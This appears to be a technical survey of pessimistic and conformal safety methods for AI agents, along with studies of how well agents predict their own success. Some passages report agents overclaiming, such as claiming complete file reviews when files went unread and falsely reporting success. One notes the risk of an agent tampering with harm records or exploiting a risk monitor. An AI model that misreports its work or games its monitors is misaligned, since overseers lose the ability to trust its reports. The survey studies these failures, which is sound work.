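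Even a guarantee on the average error rate can fail when the mix of cases changes. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate exceeded the target. With those thresholds, the error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that keeps adjusting its threshold from observed errors also failed in those 14, at all seven adjustment speeds tested. It worked much better when the data changed gradually, cutting violations from 60% to 4%. A separate monitor that saw every outcome certified none of the 16 transfers, so it gave no false assurance.

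Other methods drop the exchangeability assumption but give weaker guarantees. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses *conformal decision theory*, which limits the average loss over a long run without assumptions about how the data arise. That suits small, frequent losses. It is of little use for an agent that could erase the order database, because years of caution afterwards would lower the average loss without restoring the orders.

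### When a new policy changes the data

A developer who calibrates a threshold and then retrains the agent has a threshold for the old agent. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), from control engineering, adds a margin for the difference between one policy's trajectories and the next. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead limit how far the new policy may move. They start from a policy whose risk is already acceptable and cap the new policy's probabilities at b times the old ones:

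$$\pi_b(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big\{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\;b\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid x)\big\}.$$

Suppose the safe policy asks for a photograph 90% of the time and pays at once 10% of the time. Suppose also that a retrained agent pays at once 60% of the time and otherwise asks for a photograph. With b = 2, the capped policy pays at once a third of the time. If paying at once goes wrong in 12% of cases and asking for a photograph goes wrong in 1%, the risk is 2.1% for the safe policy, 7.6% for the retrained agent and 4.7% for the capped policy.

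The developer doesn't know these risks and estimates them from the safe policy's log. Each logged outcome is weighted by the capped policy's probability for that action divided by the safe policy's, which is 3.33 for an immediate payment and 0.74 for a photograph. The method then adds one imaginary record with the largest weight and the worst outcome. If the log reflects the true rates, the estimated risk for a cap of 2 is 4.98% with 1,000 records and 5.5% with 400, so this cap meets a 5% tolerance only with the longer log. The search starts at a very small b and stops before the first value that exceeds the tolerance, so it can't jump to a risky policy whose estimate is low by chance.

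The theorem limits the average loss to

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where B is the largest possible loss and ϵ is the average relative change in the chosen cap when a different record is left out. If that change is 2%, a tolerance of 5% becomes a guarantee of 6.9%. This holds for exact weights, which Prinster and colleagues can only approximate when there are several rounds of retraining. The mix of incoming cases also has to stay the same, so the method corrects for the agent's changed behavior but not for customers who change theirs in response.

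The method needs the probability of every action under both policies, which many providers of frontier models don't supply. The cap is also restrictive in long conversations. If b = 2 applies to a conversation of 50 steps, the ratio per step can average at most 1.014. No experiment involved tools or customers. In the one closest to an agent, a 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecular design problem. Without control, over 80% of its proposals broke the constraint. Moderate limits kept the rate down and slightly improved the designs, because fewer trials were wasted.

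### A mentor and the world's first mistake

Calibration requires examples of what goes wrong. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to protect against failures that nobody has seen or described. Their idealized agent starts with a list of possible models of the world, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights as it observes. At each step it selects models from most to least probable until they hold more than a share β of the total weight, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It lets a mentor choose the action when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

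If the agent's list includes the true model, it also includes a twin for any event that has never happened, such as the deletion of the order database. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until the deletion, then predicts zero reward forever. As in the argument against KL penalties, the twin keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight until the event happens. If β is high enough to include the twin among the models used to compute the worst case, any action that deletes the database has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks. In the KL argument the twin let the agent misbehave with little penalty, but here it makes the agent more cautious.

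With w as the true model's prior weight, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause the event is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

If c and w are both one in a thousand, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999995. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period can raise w.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. They give no rate for either, so a shop couldn't work out how many questions to expect in the first year. The mentor's policy must be on the agent's list of possible mentors, but it doesn't have to be good. If a clerk deletes the database once, the theorem no longer covers that event because it has a precedent. The protection also applies to harmless new events, such as the first refund to a new country. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge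 that the agent can be computed in practice only for very simple sets of models.

### Asking when a case looks unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives rates without relying on Bayesian beliefs. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff $\mu_t$, which the agent never observes, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it in all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

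To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent needs similar inputs to call for similar actions. Writing $\pi^m$ for the mentor's policy, the paper assumes that for some constant L,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Copying what the mentor did in a nearby case can then be only slightly more dangerous than doing what the mentor would do now. Even so, no algorithm succeeds in general. The proof divides the inputs into many small regions, each with its own right action. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls to zero, the agent never asks about most regions and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough rounds, a catastrophe that the mentor would always have avoided becomes nearly certain.

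A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. (The class needs finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated.) The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. It asks the mentor questions at random times and uses the answers to update the list, which keeps mistakes rare. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks whenever the current input is far from every earlier input where the mentor took the action it now plans to take.

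For inputs described by n numbers, regret falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The table shows these terms for a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing each input | Regret | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 99.7% |

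These are upper bounds, so a real agent might need far less help. But for inputs as detailed as a language model's embedding of a conversation, the theorem guarantees almost nothing within a million rounds. Similar text can also require opposite actions. "Delivered" and "not delivered" differ by one word, so the distance between inputs would have to reflect what matters for the refund.

The mentor must follow a fixed policy and be available before any dangerous action. Plaut and colleagues don't require the mentor to be optimal, but low regret gives little assurance of safety if the mentor also causes catastrophes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to decision processes where actions can have permanent effects. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even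 with infinitely many states and no resets.

### Trusting the most worried theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a bound on the risk of a particular action in a particular conversation, which none of the conformal guarantees provides. A program keeps a set of theories about the world, each of which assigns a probability of harm to any proposed action. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is large enough relative to the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it, the same rule used by Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory assigns to the action.

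Suppose three theories have these weights and predictions for an immediate refund.

| Theory | Current weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is genuine | 0.6 | 1% |
| The customer exaggerates | 0.3 | 5% |
| The account is stolen | 0.1 | 40% |

The weighted average is 6.1%. With a plausibility cutoff of α = 0.2, the stolen-account theory is excluded and the bound is 5%. With α = 0.05, the theory is included and the bound is 40%. As with the imitator, the cutoff is safe if α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every action at every time. With three equal priors and δ = 20%, the cutoff must be below 0.067, so only the 40% bound has this guarantee.

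The data need not be independent, and the agent's own actions may influence them. A simpler result holds for independent data. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability gives a valid bound, though the theorem doesn't establish how many are enough.

The guarantee requires the true theory to have some prior weight. If the payment system pays every refund twice and no theory on the list allows for that, every theory may predict that the refund is safe, and the bound will then be too low. More data would shift weight toward the theories that fit best, but those theories may be just as wrong about the harm.

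Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a game with ten options and 1,024 possible theories, where a reward above a threshold ended the game in an explosion. With a low cutoff, the program rejected almost every action, so it caused few explosions but earned little reward. With a high cutoff, it rarely intervened, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions that were harmful half the time. With cutoffs in between, it did about as well as the plain weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Since each theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee would require a cutoff below 0.00005, which is low enough to make the program overcautious.

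An inaccurate record of harm can also mislead the program. The theories "the refund caused harm" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the recording works. If the cutoff is low enough, both theories stay plausible, so the program can block a first attempt to tamper with the record if the true theory counts tampering as harm. Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to compute the weights, how to quickly find the plausible theory that gives the highest risk of harm, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

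### Assumptions and promises compared

| Method | What it promises | What it assumes | Weak point for an agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline pessimism | Value close to that of any well-covered comparator policy | Valid bounds, coverage, realizability, often completeness, a fixed environment | Conversations rarely repeat, so most situations have no logged outcomes |
| KnowNo | A right plan in a stated share of tasks | Exchangeable tasks, labeled right actions, a reliable helper | New kinds of task break it, and the agent may ask in most tasks |
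| Risk control on single actions | A limit on the average rate of harmful executed actions | Exchangeable actions with harm labels | Small risks add up over a long task |
| Conformal policy control | Average loss near a chosen limit after the policy changes | A safe starting policy, known action probabilities, a stable mix of cases | Probability ratios multiply over many steps |
| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | With high probability, never the first to cause a given event; eventually as good as the mentor | The true world and the mentor's policy are on the agent's lists | Intractable, with no limit on early questions |
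| Asking about unfamiliar inputs | A chance of catastrophe that approaches the mentor's, with ever rarer questions | A fixed mentor policy of limited complexity; nearby inputs suit similar actions | Detailed inputs may require almost constant help |
| Bayesian harm bound | A limit on the harm probability of each action, at all times | The true theory has prior weight, and someone can compute the posterior | A missing theory makes it invalid, and a safe cutoff may block nearly everything |

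## Measurements of how well agents predict their own success

Conformal methods keep their guarantees no matter how poor the agent's confidence scores are, but poor scores make the agent ask for help more often. Researchers have measured how well these scores predict success for agents that write code, serve customers, search the web and do simulated chores.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration. It sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. An agent that always states 77% and succeeds 22% of the time has an ECE of 0.55. *AUROC* measures discrimination, which is how well a score separates successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly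 chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subtracting 20 points from every score changes the ECE but not the AUROC. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.

### Before, during and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems that usually require changes to several files. Other copies of the same model then estimated the probability of success. They could read the code but not run the tests. Some saw only the task and the original code, some saw part of the run, and some reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change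 to the code). The table gives the average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success rate | Before the run | Three-quarters through | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) |

The averages alone show that the estimates made before and after the run are not lower bounds on the probability of success. If they were, the average estimate would be below the average probability. Gemini succeeded on 22 of 100 tasks, so by Hoeffding's inequality its average probability of success is below about 34% with 95% confidence, but its reviewers' average estimate was 77%. The same calculation gives upper limits of 47% for GPT and 39% for Claude, and their reviewers' average estimates were also far above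 these limits.

An average estimate below the success rate would not establish a lower bound on Claude's chance of success at each task either. Three-quarters of the way through the runs, Claude's average estimate had dropped to 17%, ten percentage points below its success rate. But throughout the runs, its average confidence on tasks it solved stayed within about five percentage points of its average confidence on tasks it failed. Its estimates may therefore still have been too high for the tasks it was least likely to solve.

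The evidence about discrimination is less precise. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the true figure could be anywhere from chance to fairly useful. All three models discriminated better before the run than after it, despite having less information beforehand, but none of the differences is individually statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that discrimination worsens because a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer.

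### Looking for bugs, and recalibrating

Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a small, sensible-looking patch an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed. Across all tasks, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Each review cost a little over twice as much.

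The prompt could have helped by making reviewers better at recognizing bad patches or by lowering every estimate. It did the second for GPT, whose estimates fell by 0.12 on failed patches and 0.11 on successful ones. *Platt scaling*, which fits a logistic curve from stated confidence to observed success, reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01 without a new prompt. For the other two models, estimates fell more on failed patches than on successful ones (0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini, and 0.16 against 0.08 for Claude). The prompt may have helped these models recognize bad patches, but the differences could also be due to chance.

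An ECE of 0.01 is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting 35% for every task would give an ECE of zero. That constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.23, better than the 0.31 for GPT's best prompt. Constant forecasts at the average success rates of Gemini and Claude would score 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 0.51 and 0.26 for their best prompts. Recalibration requires labeled outcomes and makes the average prediction correct.

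Kaddour and colleagues also tried a simple form of pessimism, taking the lower of the estimates from before and after the run. For GPT, this lower estimate was still 29 points too high on average, and its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.68 for the higher estimate. Requiring agreement between models would not have helped much either. Before the run, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

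### Scores from simulated customer service

Oh and colleagues tested three scores on τ²-bench, whose retail tasks resemble the refund shop. The scores were the improbability of the agent's text, the entropy of its token probabilities, and its stated confidence. They averaged each score over the whole conversation and computed the AUROC of the average.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Improbability of text | Entropy | Stated confidence |
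|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Only GPT-4.1's scores on telecom tasks had a statistically significant rank correlation with outcomes. Kimi-K2.5 failed so few telecom tasks that its figures there are imprecise. On retail tasks, none of the scores did much better than chance. These figures measure only discrimination, which is how well the scores separate successes from failures. Calibration isn't defined for the first two scores because they are not probabilities of success.

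### How confidence changes over a long run

An average over a conversation can't show at which step a score goes wrong, so Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed. Their measure, *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE), pairs each estimate with the final outcome of the run and computes the ECE over all the pairs. It requires no labels for individual steps. It also avoids multiplying step probabilities, which can give a miscalibrated estimate for the run even when the probability for each step is calibrated.

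But pooling the steps can hide errors. Suppose an agent always states a 60% chance of success, when 80% of runs at early checkpoints will succeed and only 40% of those still going at late checkpoints will. If half the predictions come from each stage, the pooled error is zero, even though the agent is off by 20 points at every checkpoint. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the *signed gap*, which is average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, for each stage of the run.

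| Model | Task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Factual questions, up to 6 steps | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same questions | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld chores, up to 50 steps | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same chores | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents were far too confident late in their runs, though Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 checkpoints. Successful runs tend to end early, so most runs still going near the limit will fail, and the agents didn't lower their estimates enough to reflect this. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, confidence instead fell as the runs went on. One difference is that they took estimates at fixed fractions of each run, so short and long runs counted equally at every stage. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black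 and Sourbut, 2025) found, however, that several frontier models became more overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks.

A monitor could use the number of steps directly. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic formula that predicts success from the step number alone. On the chores, it reached an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for stated confidence. Llama's 0.29 is well below chance, so a monitor that trusted its confidence would do worse than one that ignored it. On the factual questions, Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, and for Qwen2.5-32B there was no reliable difference. Whether stated confidence adds anything to the step number appears to depend on the model and the task.

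Recalibration doesn't fix the drift. Fitting one monotone curve to all of Qwen2.5-32B's checkpoints reduced its TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but the gaps at late steps hardly changed. For Llama, the same procedure brought the TC-ECE below 0.001 by forecasting about 11% at every step, which is the share of checkpoints that came from successful runs.

Lin and colleagues also used the chores to measure directly how errors cluster. They calculated the correlation between getting a step right and having made no earlier errors, and compared repeated attempts at the same game so that differences in difficulty could not produce it. The correlation depended on what counted as right. For Qwen, it was 0.04 if a step only had to avoid moving away from the goal, and 0.40 if it had to make progress. For Llama, the figures were 0.02 and 0.27.

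In runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both agents stated about 85% confidence in the wrong action. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to needing only as many steps to finish as it had before the error. Only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, mainly because the repair had used up the step budget, according to Lin and colleagues.

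### When the work is finished

Confidence can be much more informative at the end of a run than halfway through. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on difficult research questions, with tools for searching and reading web pages. Halfway through, the agents stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded, and none of the scores tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the last step, stated confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones well, with an AUROC of 0.85, but it was still poorly calibrated, since its average of 65% was too high.

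Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, 87% of runs contained an explicit switch to a different line of search, and an agent's confidence in a line it later drops is largely unrelated to the final answer. Command-line tasks are different because commands have lasting effects. On those tasks, three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point.

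An AUROC of 0.85 after the work is done is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for reviews of finished patches, probably because the evidence available at the end differs. A research agent has often found a page that confirms its answer, or has failed to find one, whereas a reviewer who can't run the tests sees only that a patch looks reasonable. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

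Results for newer models fit the idea that agents report their success accurately when their work can be checked. *AutoformBench* (2026) had nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, formalize advanced mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents' final reports of "solved" or "unsolved" agreed with independent grading in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and the other ten were all false claims of success.

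Other kinds of work gave less reassuring results. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% when answering questions with tools and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version of the test and somewhat overconfident on a version with buried evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tara Research Team (2026) asked agents built on frontier models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left some files unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The agent didn't have to forecast anything here, because the run's transcript recorded which files it had opened.

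Agents also differ in how informative their claims of success are. *CURA* (2026) compared two computer-use agents on 361 tasks. When the stronger one, based on qwen3.7-plus, reported success, it was right 80.7% of the time. But it succeeded on 80.3% of all tasks, so its reports of success gave almost no information about which tasks it had completed. The weaker agent's claims were right 44.9% of the time, against an overall success rate of 31.3%. It also reported failure 142 times, while the stronger agent never did. A company that switched models could not assume that what it had learned about the old agent's reports applied to the new one's.

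More capable models may be better calibrated on some tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points on two benchmarks, while two models with 9 billion parameters were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. One of the smaller models estimated an 88% chance of success on a task that it then failed in all 32 attempts. However, Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at discrimination, with Claude models as an exception.

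### Hard tasks and failing runs

An AUROC computed over many tasks combines the ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones with the ability to tell failing runs from successful runs at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's success rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty runs, although it uses no information about individual runs. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.5 because every run gets the same score.

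In the large collections of repeated runs, over 99.93% of the comparisons behind the pooled AUROC were between runs on different tasks or by different models. Early in a run, the within-task AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.55, whether the monitor read the agent's text or the model's internal states. Within-task AUROC improved later in the run and was higher for weaker agents.

Few of the other studies can separate the two abilities. Kaddour and colleagues, for instance, had only one run of each model on each task, so their AUROCs may largely reflect how difficult the tasks were. Predicting difficulty could still help a shop decide which cases to give to a clerk from the start. But pessimism requires ranking the actions available within a single conversation, and the difficulty of the case is the same for all of them.

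Training can improve an agent's stated confidence, but mostly by bringing average confidence closer to the actual success rate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt each ALFWorld task six times and rewarded it at every step for stating a confidence close to the run's eventual outcome. Four versions of this training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this reduction came from lower average confidence, which fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful runs.

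Discrimination also improved after training, with the pooled AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But the within-task AUROC, which compares attempts at the same task, did not rise significantly. It was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after. When Hathidara repeated the training in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07.

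### Reading the model's internal states

A model's activations may contain information about success that doesn't show in its text. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested this on three open coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which attempted Bash, SQL and Python tasks in at most ten turns. One probe averages the last-layer activations from the end of each action over the run, reduces the average to 64 numbers and uses a logistic model to predict success from them. A second probe uses 28 measures of how the activations change during the run.

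They compared the probes with two scores based on token probabilities. One is the average probability of the agent's tokens. The other, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, combines 48 features of how the probabilities change over a run. The table gives each model's range of AUROCs across the three kinds of task.

| Model | Average token probability | Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Better of the two probes |
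|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.56–0.63 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.71–0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.51–0.70 | 0.58–0.80 | 0.70–0.84 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.45–0.52 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.73–0.79 |

In all nine combinations of model and task, one of the probes had the best AUROC and the best Brier score. Its lead in AUROC over Holistic Trajectory Calibration ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. The smallest leads could be noise, especially on Bash, which had only 200 tasks. A probe had the lowest ECE in only three of the nine combinations, and a score based on token probabilities had the lowest in the other six. But a low ECE doesn't mean that a score can separate successes from failures. For DeepSeek on Python tasks, the average token probability had an ECE of 0.002 after recalibration, but its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance.

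Mammen and colleagues didn't compare the probes with stated confidence. The probes use activations from the whole run, so the results concern runs that are nearly over.

The test also gives little evidence about whether scores predict success with unfamiliar tools. Mammen and colleagues trained each probe on four-fifths of a benchmark's tasks and tested it on the rest, so the test tasks involved the same kind of environment as the training tasks. Hathidara retrained the agent for each new environment. Lin and colleagues mention that Holistic Trajectory Calibration was tested outside the domains it was fitted on, but even a good average there would describe only those benchmarks. If the refund shop gave its agent a new tool for sending couriers, the shop would need outcomes from runs that use the tool to find out whether high-scoring runs still tend to succeed.

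## Experiments with pessimistic penalties on language models

A score that predicts success poorly can still be useful if the rule that acts on it limits the damage from its errors. For single responses, there is a pessimistic rule with a proof, and researchers have tested it on real language models. There is much less evidence for agents that take many steps.

### Choosing one response by rejection

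In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-N sampling. Like best-of-N, it uses samples from the base model and needs no further training. A parameter β sets how cautious it is. Let $\hat r(y)$ be the reward model's score for response y, and let $R_{\max}$ be the highest possible score. The method works as follows.

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
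2. Find the threshold λ that the scores exceed by β on average, counting scores below λ as zero excess:
$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\{\hat r(y_i)-\lambda,\,0\}=\beta.$$
3. Draw N more responses and go through them in order. Accept each with probability
$$\frac{\max\{\hat r(y)-\lambda,\,0\}}{R_{\max}-\lambda},$$
and return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one more random response.

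The threshold λ is the value for which multiplying each base probability by $\max\{\hat r(y)-\lambda,0\}/\beta$ gives probabilities that add up to 1. The resulting distribution is the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, and the accepted responses approximately follow it. A larger β lowers the threshold, so the rule becomes less selective and stays closer to the base model.

Suppose the refund agent's base model has three possible responses to a complaint, and the reward model badly overrates one of them. With β = 0.1 and a maximum score of 1, the threshold is 0.334.

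| Response | Base probability | Score | Chance of acceptance when drawn | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a photograph | 60% | 0.5 | 25% | 99.3% |
| Pay at once | 39.9% | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund double the price | 0.1% | 1.0 (true value 0) | 100% | 0.7% |

Best-of-N returns the double refund whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 1% of the time with 10 samples, 63% with 1,000 and almost always with 8,192. Under the pessimistic rule, responses don't compete with each other. The rule accepts one after about seven draws on average, and the double refund is at most 6.7 times as likely as under the base model. Drawing more samples only makes the threshold more accurate and reduces the chance that no response is accepted, which is 20% with 10 samples and negligible with 100. Best-of-10 does about as well here, so the advantage of the pessimistic rule is that the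 user doesn't have to know when to stop sampling.

The theorem has the same form. Let ε² again be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses, and $C^c$ the coverage coefficient of comparator c. Once N exceeds roughly $R_{\max}/\beta$, up to a logarithmic factor, the shortfall is at most of order

$$\sqrt{C^c\varepsilon^2}+\beta C^c+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

N does not appear in this bound, so performance can decline as N grows, but not below the level the bound guarantees. The corresponding bound for best-of-N includes a term $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, which reaches 1 at 400 samples if ε is 0.05. Even with the best N, the bound on best-of-N's loss shrinks only like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in general, so making the reward model's error eight times smaller reduces it by a factor of four. With the best β, the pessimistic rule's bound shrinks by a factor of eight and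 matches the coverage lower bound up to a constant. The best β depends on $C^c$ and ε, and a developer may know neither.

### Results against best-of-N

Huang and colleagues used about 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and 512 harder mathematics problems (MATH). They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and repeatedly resampled from them. The four reward models, from smallest to largest, were OASST, Gemma-RM, Llama-RM and ArmoRM.

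Each cell below gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, first for the pessimistic rule and then for best-of-8,192. A change of 100 means accuracy doubled.

| Base model and task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | 1 / −6 | 6 / 4 | 12 / 12 | 12 / 13 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | −1 / −6 | 14 / 8 | 24 / 25 | 21 / 16 |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | 3 / 3 | 18 / 15 | 41 / 42 | 27 / 22 |
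| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | 0 / −3 | 1 / 1 | 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 |
| Phi-3-Small, MMLU | −2 / −4 | 8 / 6 | 14 / 14 | 7 / 8 |
| Phi-3-Small, MATH | −2 / −5 | 10 / 5 | 20 / 20 | 13 / 8 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4 / −12 | 25 / 22 | 57 / 58 | 53 / 64 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 1 / −2 | 15 / 13 | 35 / 37 | 25 / 22 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 10 / −20 | 46 / 47 | 130 / 133 | 91 / 102 |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | 5 / −4 | 14 / 11 | 28 / 27 | 30 / 30 |
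| Llama-3-3B, MMLU | 17 / 17 | 22 / 20 | 47 / 44 | 47 / 53 |

Before rounding, the pessimistic rule did better in 28 of the 44 comparisons and worse in 15, with one tie. The reward model made more difference than the task. Pessimism did better in 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of 22 with the two larger ones. Only six of the 44 differences exceed two combined standard errors. Five of them favor pessimism, all with OASST, the smallest reward model. The sixth, for Mistral-7B on GSM8K with ArmoRM, favors best-of-N.

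Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for that kind of result. On one GSM8K question they examined, using responses from a different base model, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct responses, so picking the top-scoring response was safe. In such a case, a cautious rule lowers accuracy without adding protection. Their theory also predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is near-optimal when answers are simply right or wrong. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage under finer grading, for instance of a whole proof, but left that for later work. A small trial on open-ended chat requests was too noisy to show which of the two methods did better.

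The comparison also favors pessimism somewhat, because the table uses the best β for the pessimistic rule and a fixed, very large N for best-of-N. The pessimistic rule was less prone to decline over a range of β values, but avoiding a decline entirely usually required tuning. To do that tuning, a developer would need a set of questions with known answers, which could also be used to tune N.

### One response at a time

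The theorem concerns a single response to a fixed prompt, and its ε² is the reward model's error for that prompt. The guarantee is therefore weak for an unusual complaint on which the reward model has a large error, even if it is accurate on average.

The rule could choose the agent's next message without having to undo failed attempts, because drawing and rejecting messages changes nothing in the shop. But to choose well, the rule would need a reward model that predicts how the whole conversation will end, as a Q-function does, and that is accurate in conversations shaped by the agent's own earlier choices.

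The limit on how far a model can depart from the base model also weakens over a conversation, because the likelihood ratios of the messages multiply. If each of ten messages can become 6.7 times as likely, the whole conversation can become about 170 million times as likely. Jiang and Xie mention that companies already learn from logs by reweighting past choices in one-step problems, where these ratios don't multiply.

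### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

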